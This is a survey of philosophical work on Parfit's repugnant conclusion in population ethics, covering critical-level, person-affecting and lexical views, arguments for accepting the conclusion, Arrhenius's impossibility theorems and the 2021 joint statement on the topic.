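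Something close to the repugnant conclusion also remains. A scores 900 billion, and a life at 11 contributes 1, so more than 900 billion lives at 11 are better than A. If we raised the critical level to 50, only lives above 50 could outweigh A, which is hardly repugnant if such lives are quite good. But adding three lives at 5 would then be worse than adding one life at −50. Greaves presents this as a dilemma, because moving the level in either direction makes one of the two problems worse. Bossert and colleagues report that the only critical level that avoids the sadistic conclusion is zero, which gives the total view.

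Parfit considered a gentler proposal, the Valueless Level (section 139). Lives that are below this level but still good for the people who live them make the outcome neither better nor worse. Lives slightly above the level can count for slightly more than nothing, so value need not jump suddenly. If the same people could be at 8 or at 5, it would still be better for them to be at 8, because Parfit gave quality a value of its own. With the Valueless Level at 10, twenty lives at 5 add nothing, while one life at −50 makes things worse. Adding the twenty lives is therefore better than adding the one, which is the intuitive answer that the critical-level view did not give.

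Lives that are worth living but below the level count for nothing, so they cannot make up for suffering. The view therefore implies that a large enough future with ten billion people just below the level for every one person whose life is not worth living is worse than having no future people. And because the value of good lives above the level has no upper limit, some vast population barely above it is still better than A. Parfit thought these results less bad than the conclusions they replaced, but still implausible (section 141). Raising the level makes the second result easier to accept but the first harder.

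Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, shows that we can avoid both conclusions if we accept some strange consequences. One proposed ranking has two parts. The first rises with total welfare towards a ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the *n*th root of the product of all *n* levels), which counts as zero if anyone is at zero or below.

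Suppose the ceiling is 100 and the first part is already close to it when total welfare reaches one trillion. A then scores nearly 200, and no population at welfare 1 scores more than 101. But adding one person at zero to a utopia of trillions of people at 1,000 lowers its score from nearly 1,100 to below 100, and no benefit to everyone else could raise it above 100 again. Another of Sakamoto's rankings gives up continuity instead. It compares outcomes first by their lives at or below zero and considers lives above zero only to break ties, so one life slightly below zero outweighs any amount of happiness. Sakamoto regards both results as unacceptable.

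### Person-affecting views

Some philosophers think all these formulas are mistaken from the start because they treat people as containers for welfare. Parfit quoted a writer who compared sentient beings to boilers, which convert the potential happiness of a piece of land into actual happiness. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better, or good, for someone.

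Parfit distinguished two main forms of the person-affecting view (sections 134 to 136). On the narrow principle, an outcome is worse than the alternative if it is worse for, or bad for, the people who live in it. Suppose nobody lives in both A and Z. Z is not bad for the people in it, since their lives are worth living. It is also not worse for them than A, because they would never have existed in A, and never existing would not have been better for them. The narrow principle therefore does not imply that Z is worse than A, and, like Narveson's proposal, it leaves the non-identity problem unsolved.

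A person-affecting view can contradict itself. In one possible outcome, Jack has a terrible life and Jill never exists. In another, Jill has a terrible life and Jack never exists. Each outcome is bad for someone who lives in it and good for nobody, so on this view each is worse than the other.

Under the wide principle, causing someone to exist can benefit that person, and we can compare benefits to different people. The woman should wait because the healthier child would gain more from existing. But we must then choose between total and average benefits. If we choose the total, Z is better than A because its inhabitants together receive more. Parfit thought this made the repugnant conclusion harder to resist, because the claim that it is better to benefit people more is harder to deny than the claim that more happiness is better. If we choose the average, A is better than Z, but we face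 the problems of the average view again.

Another idea is to count only the people who exist in both outcomes. Assume that the ten billion people in A also exist in A+ and B, and that A+ and B contain the same twenty billion people:

- A and A+ are equally good, because the ten billion people they share are at 100 in each.
- B is better than A+, because half of the people gain 30 and the other half lose only 20.
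- A is better than B, because the people they share are at 100 in A and at 80 in B.

So B is better than A+, which is as good as A, which is better than B. This violates transitivity. We could avoid the violation by counting only people who exist in every available option. With all three outcomes available, A and A+ would tie and B would be worst. But if A were not available, B would be better than A+, so the ranking of B and A+ would depend on whether A was an option. We would also ignore the ten billion people who gain 30 in the move from A+ to B, merely because they would not exist in A.

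Simply saying that adding a person is neutral does not help much. As Greaves explains, following Broome, if adding someone at welfare 5 leaves the outcome exactly as good, and so does adding the same person at 100, then the two additions must be equally good, but they plainly are not. If adding someone makes the outcome incomparable with the original, we can't say that a future of bliss is better than a hellish one when different people would live in each.

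### Meacham's harm-minimising view

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham tries to meet all four of Parfit's requirements. He asks which options are permissible, and thinks that which outcome is better matters only insofar as it bears on permissibility. He defines a person's harm in an outcome as the highest welfare she could have had in any available option minus her welfare in that outcome, counting never existing as zero welfare. An option is permissible if no other option does less harm in total.

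His important addition is to pair as many people as possible across outcomes, even when they are different people in the ordinary sense. He pairs people who already exist with themselves, and chooses the remaining pairings to keep each option's harm as low as possible. The two children a woman could have are therefore paired with each other, and she does harm if she has the worse-off child. In the choice between A and Z, ten billion people in Z are paired with the people in A. Each is 99 units below her best level, so choosing Z does 990 billion units of harm, and choosing A does none.

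The view also implies all three judgements in the mere addition paradox. If we can choose only between A and A+, neither does any harm and both are permissible. If we can choose only between A+ and B, we must choose B, because it does 200 billion units of harm and A+ does 300 billion. If we can choose only between A and B, we must choose A. When all three are available, only A is permissible.

So A+ is permissible when A is the only alternative but wrong when B is also available, although neither A nor A+ has changed. This violates a standard principle of decision theory, that adding an option should not affect how we rank the existing ones. Meacham accepts the violation and counts it as a strength, because he can prove that no theory can satisfy the principle while keeping all three judgements and always permitting at least one option. This proof is a weaker reason to accept the violation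 for anyone willing to give up one of the judgements.

Other cases are harder to accept. Suppose we can create nobody, two people with welfare levels of 5 and 10, or two people with levels of 6 and 9. Each pair includes someone who is 1 below her counterpart in the other pair, so Meacham's view requires us to create nobody. The same would be true if all four lives were a thousand units better. Meacham suspects that we find this odd because we are still relying on the principle he rejects. His view also forbids creating two people if one life would be just bad enough not to be worth living, however good the other would be, because the happy person's happiness gives us no reason to create her. He does not find this counterintuitive.

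One might also ask whether harm to a counterpart who is really someone else is still harm to a person. Meacham concedes that we could reasonably call the view only "person-affecting-ish", but thinks a view that solves Parfit's problems is interesting whatever we call it.

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes a person-affecting view on which our reasons for an act depend wholly on what could be said for or against it from the points of view of particular individuals. According to *Rethinking the Person Affecting Approaches in Population Ethics*, newer person-affecting approaches lead back to the repugnant conclusion when we combine them with certain plausible principles. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) argues against all such views. The first half of the argument is that narrow views imply at least one of three implausible verdicts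 in an expanded version of the non-identity case.

Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, argues from imaginary cases in which one person divides into several. We can ask whether it would be better for an existing person to divide into a vast number of successors with lives barely worth living than to have a single excellent life. If person-affecting views treat the successors as continuations of someone who already exists, they face the same kinds of problem about numbers as the views they were meant to replace. Thornley argues that they can avoid these problems only by being "not so person-affecting after all".

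## Should the conclusion be accepted, and can any theory avoid it?

Every view so far that ranks A above Z has an implication that many people find hard to accept. Some philosophers therefore accept that Z is better. Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, names Richard Hare, John Mackie, Jesper Ryberg and Torbjörn Tännsjö as philosophers who find the conclusion acceptable. Michael Huemer has also defended it at length.

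### The case for accepting it

The main argument for accepting the conclusion is that the premises leading to Z are more credible than the intuition against it. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) compares three worlds. In the first, a million people have welfare 100. In the second, the same people have 101 and 99 million others have 1. In the third, all hundred million have 3. Huemer thinks the second world is better than the first because everyone who would exist in either has a self-interested reason to prefer it. The original people gain a little, and the others would rather live at 1 than not live at all. The third world is better than the second for the same reasons that favour B over A+, so by transitivity it is better than the first.

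Parfit could deny the last step on the grounds that the best lives fall from 101 to 3. But as we saw with Raised A Plus, that reply is much weaker when the steps are small.

Huemer also defends transitivity. Suppose four unrelated things form a cycle, with P better than Q, Q better than R, R better than S, and S better than P. P and R together should be better than Q and S together, since P is better than Q and R is better than S. But Q is also better than R, and S is better than P, so Q and S together should be better than P and R together. Each pair would then be better than the other, which is impossible. Someone who shares Temkin's doubts could reply that comparing pairs in this way assumes that a thing's value stays the same whatever we compare it with.

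Huemer grants that we can sometimes reject an argument without finding its flaw, as most people do with Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. But he thinks we should be ready to revise an intuition if it conflicts with other firm intuitions, if we can explain how the mistake might arise, if several independent arguments count against it, if no good theory supports it, or if the opposite view has a natural explanation. He argues that all five conditions hold for the intuition about Z. The natural explanation for the opposite view is that Z contains more of what makes life worth living.

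Some of the independent arguments start from what is good for a single person. Jacob Nebel assumed that an extra chance of existing with a life worth living is better for the person who gets it. Many people would question that assumption, but Francis (2023) reaches the conclusion without it in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*.

### Can we trust our reaction to Z?

When we compare A and Z, we may be asking ourselves which we would rather live in. Huemer thinks this question affects our judgement even if we know it is the wrong one to ask, as it ignores how many other people get to live. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, adds that if our own prospects did matter, we should also count our much greater chance of existing in Z.

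Large numbers are another possible source of error. Huemer, following John Broome, observes that beyond a certain size all numbers feel much the same. If we imagine Z's two trillion people as we would imagine two billion, we underestimate its total welfare by a factor of a thousand.

Parfit agreed that people misjudge large numbers, and gave the example of what natural selection can do in millions of years. But he denied that this explains our reaction to Z. He argued that we believe *no* number of lives barely worth living would be better than many very good ones, and that we can understand this belief without imagining any particular number. We can, but that does not make the belief reliable. Someone who thinks natural selection could never produce an eye, however long it had, also holds a belief about every number of years, and is wrong. But the arguments for Z also rely on judgements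 about enormous populations, so if we distrust all such judgements, we lose some of the support for the premises too.

Tännsjö tests the intuition by changing what the lives are like. He argues that if the conclusion is repugnant in itself, it should seem repugnant in every instance. He imagines A as ten billion blue whales that each feed contentedly for eighty years and accumulate 1,000 units of happiness. Z contains vast numbers of ordinary people who sleep for a third of their lives, are anxious, lovesick or grieving for another third, and are quite happy for the rest, ending up with 1 unit each. Tännsjö doubts that the whale world seems better than Z.

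Tännsjö concedes that the repugnant conclusion is false if there is even one excellent population that no version of Z could surpass. Parfit therefore needs only his own example, in which the people in Z have drab lives without any of the best things. Tännsjö replies that this example troubles us because higher goods are lost, not because the numbers are large. But someone who holds Parfit's lexical view can accept that explanation and still think A is better.

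### Are lives in Z like our own?

Tännsjö also suggests that ordinary lives in rich countries, with their ups and downs, may be only just worth living. Z would then be a much more populous version of a world we know, and A would be the world we have trouble imagining.

Petersen doubts this. Suppose a man loses an arm, has to give up golf and tennis, and never enjoys chess and darts nearly as much. His life is significantly worse but surely still worth living, which could not be true if it had been barely worth living before. Tännsjö answers that members of a disabled people's organisation have told him their lives became different, not worse. Petersen accepts that many people adapt this way. But he taught philosophy for a year to people with mental illnesses, and all those he talked to said their lives were significantly worse than before but still worth living. This evidence is informal,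 but it suggests that some ordinary lives are well above zero.

He also finds "barely worth living" ambiguous, since it can describe each day or the whole life. If every day is slightly good, a long life can add up to a lot. A life that is only just above zero as a whole might be neutral throughout except for one good moment, and nobody would say that our lives are like that. Parfit's conclusion also applies to this second kind of life, so comparing Z with ordinary life cannot make every version of the conclusion acceptable.

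Nils Holtug and Arrhenius object that how well off we are is irrelevant, because the difference between A and Z is what seems repugnant. Arrhenius asks us to suppose that everyone alive now has a life barely worth living. He thinks it would obviously be better for the same number of people to have excellent lives than for there to be many more people like us. Petersen is less sure, and compares giving his father a drug that would make him very happy for fifty more years with having a child who would live an ordinary life. But a parent may have special reasons to want a child, so we can learn little from the example about populations of billions.

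*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how widely people share some of these intuitions. Participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and also those with higher average welfare, and prompting them to reflect strengthened the preference for higher totals. They thought it good to create happy people, which supports one premise of the case for Z. But they also judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. Parfit used that verdict against the average view in Hell Three, so a common judgement may still be a poor basis for a theory.

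### The very repugnant conclusion

The total view also implies what Arrhenius named the very repugnant conclusion, which many people find harder to accept. According to this conclusion, any population with excellent lives is worse than one with any number of terrible lives, provided the second also has enough lives barely worth living. For example, A has a total of one trillion. Replacing it with ten billion people at −100 and three trillion at 1 would raise the total to two trillion, so on the total view the replacement would be better.

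A defender can argue that the very repugnant conclusion adds no new problem about population size. Suppose twenty trillion people live at 0.9, and that this is better than A. If ten billion of them then fall to −100 while all the others rise to 1, the losses come to about one trillion and the gains to about two trillion. If enough small gains can outweigh severe suffering, the second population is better than the first, and so also better than A. This exchange, which happens among a fixed number of people, is what makes the very repugnant conclusion worse than the original.

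Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can still refuse to accept suffering in exchange for many small gains. She might give suffering extra weight, as Caviola and colleagues found that people do. Their participants judged a population good overall only when happy people outnumbered unhappy ones. But extra weight only raises the number of small gains needed to outweigh the suffering, so to avoid the very repugnant conclusion by weighting suffering, she has to say that no number would be enough.

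### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

The mere addition paradox showed that a few attractive principles conflict. Later theorems use weaker principles, so that a wider range of theories must violate at least one of them. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, argued that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications. Arrhenius (2009) then proved that no ranking can satisfy the following five conditions, which are also those of his "sixth" theorem:

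- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** Raising enough people from lives barely worth living to excellent lives can make up for a slight loss to one person, however badly off that person is.
- **Non-Elitism.** A slight loss to one better-off person is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.
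- **Weak Non-Sadism.** For some number of people at some level of suffering, adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many of the latter there are.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** Whoever exists already, there is some excellent population and some group of suffering people such that adding the excellent population is at least as good as adding the suffering group with any number of lives barely worth living.

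To see the conflict, suppose that a million people at −50 are enough for Weak Non-Sadism. Take them as the people who exist already. Suppose also that Weak Quality Addition then holds for population A and a second million people at −50. We can start with the first million and A together, and make four changes:

1. Replace the million sufferers with a vast number of people at 0.7. By Weak Non-Sadism, the result is at least as good.
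2. Bring everyone to 0.8. The people in A lose a great deal, but if enough others gain, repeated use of Non-Elitism makes this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 0.9, which is better by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. Let two million people fall to −50 and raise everyone else to 1. Non-Extreme Priority lets us exchange their fall for excellent lives for enough other people, and Non-Elitism lets us spread those gains more widely until everyone else is at 1.

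A population made up of both groups of sufferers and a vast number of people at welfare level 1 is better than one made up of the first group of sufferers and A. Weak Quality Addition implies the opposite.

The theories discussed above avoid the impossibility result in different ways. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition. The average view, critical-level views and ordinary variable-value views violate Weak Non-Sadism, for the same reasons that they imply the sadistic conclusion. Geometrism and Parfit's lexical view violate Non-Elitism. Temkin could keep all five conditions and give up transitivity, which every step of the proof requires.

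### A theorem without mere addition

Someone who already thinks that adding good lives can make an outcome worse may not find Weak Non-Sadism compelling. To block the mere addition paradox, she must think adding enough barely good lives to a wonderful population makes it worse than Z. But a population with trillions of wonderful lives for every terrible one may still be better than Z. If so, she has a reason to think adding the barely good lives is worse than adding the terrible ones.

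The newer Additive Impossibility Result replaces Weak Non-Sadism with a condition that is hard to deny, that a large enough population of people in severe suffering is, by itself, worse than any population in which everyone has a good life. Critical-level views violate this condition. With a critical level of 10, ten billion people at −50 score −600 billion, while a hundred billion people at 1 score −900 billion, so the suffering population ranks as better. That seems a good reason to reject such views.

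The theorem also has a stronger quality condition. Some excellent population must be a better addition than a group of sufferers with any number of barely good lives, and the same excellent population must do whoever else exists. The contradiction is a circle, in which each population is better than the one before:

1. A vast population lives at 0.9.
2. Some of these people fall to −51, and all the others rise to 1. If enough people gain, this is better.
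3. Most of the sufferers stay as they are, but A exists in place of the remaining sufferers and everyone at 1. This is better by the quality condition.
4. The people in A and the sufferers are all at −50. If there are enough sufferers, their gain of 1 each outweighs what the people in A lose, by Non-Elitism.
5. The vast population at 0.9 is better again, because everyone in it has a good life.

A critic can still reject a few of the proof's conditions. One is that we can get from any level of welfare to any lower one in a finite number of small steps. Erik Carlson suggests that a little more pain might sometimes cause a sharp drop in welfare, for instance by making some important good impossible. But pain usually interferes with a good such as friendship gradually, so sudden drops seem unlikely to rule out every such sequence of steps. A critic could also allow cycles of betterness, but a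 person whose choices follow such a cycle may pay a little for each exchange and end up with what she had at the start.

She could also say, with Parfit, that the populations in some steps are only imprecisely comparable, or that their ranking depends on which other options are available. Either view is less extreme than holding that it is better to spare one well-off person a slight loss than to help any number of worse-off people, but it still denies that helping them is better. A similar conflict arises if the well-off person faces only a tiny risk of loss. The remaining option is to give up the quality condition and accept a form of the very repugnant conclusion.

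Considering only which outcomes to choose, without ranking them, does not avoid these problems either. In *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, Stewart shows that the mere addition paradox persists if we assume that choosing in stages gives the same result as choosing from all the options at once.

### What if other people exist anyway?

A and Z are usually the only populations in their worlds, but in practice we always add people to a world where others have already lived. Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that rival views also have repugnant implications once we include people whom our choice does not affect.

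Suppose that 1,000 people live at welfare 0. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to 0.990, while adding 200,000 people at 1 raises it to 0.995. The second addition is therefore better on the average view, although it consists only of lives barely worth living. In one of Spears and Budolfson's own examples, ten people live at −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. Adding the ten brings the average to −0.5, and adding the 10,000 brings it to about −0.01. The average view therefore favours adding the 10,000, whereas the total view favours adding the ten.

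Spears and Budolfson's theorem covers the total view, the average view and many variable-value views. It relies mainly on much the same assumption as the proof by Bossert and colleagues, that a large enough group at one level outweighs everyone else. Any view the theorem covers implies even the very repugnant conclusion for some unaffected population. Spears and Budolfson say that people who died long ago have nothing to do with what seems repugnant about choosing Z. If the original conclusion disqualifies a theory, the version with an unaffected population should too. Since they think no plausible theory escapes that version, they infer that neither conclusion disqualifies a theory.

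The new conclusion is weaker than Parfit's. On the total view, adding enough lives at 1 is better than adding A, whoever else exists. On the average view, adding a larger group at 1 can be better only if the people already there have an average below 1, which makes them worse off on average than the people in Z. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, explain this by proving that as the unaffected population grows, the average view comes to rank additions as a critical-level view would, with the critical level at that population's average. This gives the total view if the average is 0, but if it is 50, each life at 1 counts as a loss.

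A defender of the average view can say that it still ranks A above Z, and that adding ten excellent lives to a thousand neutral ones does not produce a world like A. But she then has to let the welfare of unaffected people determine which addition is better, which Parfit criticized in his Egyptology objection. Spears and Budolfson show that avoiding Parfit's original case is a smaller advantage than it seemed. But this doesn't show that we should stop counting such implications against a theory, since we could also count them against the average view.

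Spears and Budolfson widen the conclusion further to include critical-level and rank-weighted views, so that the tiny benefits can go to people who exist anyway. This version is closer to the old question of whether many small benefits can outweigh a great harm than to Parfit's worry about replacing excellent lives with a larger number of poor ones.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, also criticise lexical views. If higher goods always take priority, one more minute of opera for one person could outweigh everyone else going from a life with plenty of ordinary pleasure to one of nothing but severe intestinal pain. This is a strong objection to views that add up higher goods and give them absolute priority. Parfit's view does not clearly imply this result, since his claim was about whole lives, not separate pleasures.

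### The 2021 statement

Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that the conflict between plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They do not jointly endorse the conclusion or the total view.

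Their reasons differ. Some think the theorems are good arguments for the conclusion, or that our intuitions about it are unreliable. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context, or give more weight to what a theory implies about choices we could really face. Each signatory accepts at least one of the arguments in the statement, and some reject others.

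Zuber and colleagues also quote a remark by Parfit from a paper published in 2017, after his death. He called some of his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because "We cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". This is hard to reconcile with his 2016 defence of the lexical view, which relied on the repugnant conclusion being less plausible than the denial of a premise. Zuber and colleagues add that Parfit might never have agreed with their three claims.

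Some readers objected that the statement contained little new argument, and that a long list of eminent names puts pressure on people who disagree. They also pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field to see how many others would have signed an opposing statement. Defenders replied that collecting scattered arguments is useful when most researchers have not taken them up. The number of signatures is not evidence that Z is better than A, but the central claim does not depend on that. Someone can think the repugnant conclusion false, count it heavily against the total view, and still prefer that view if every alternative has worse faults.
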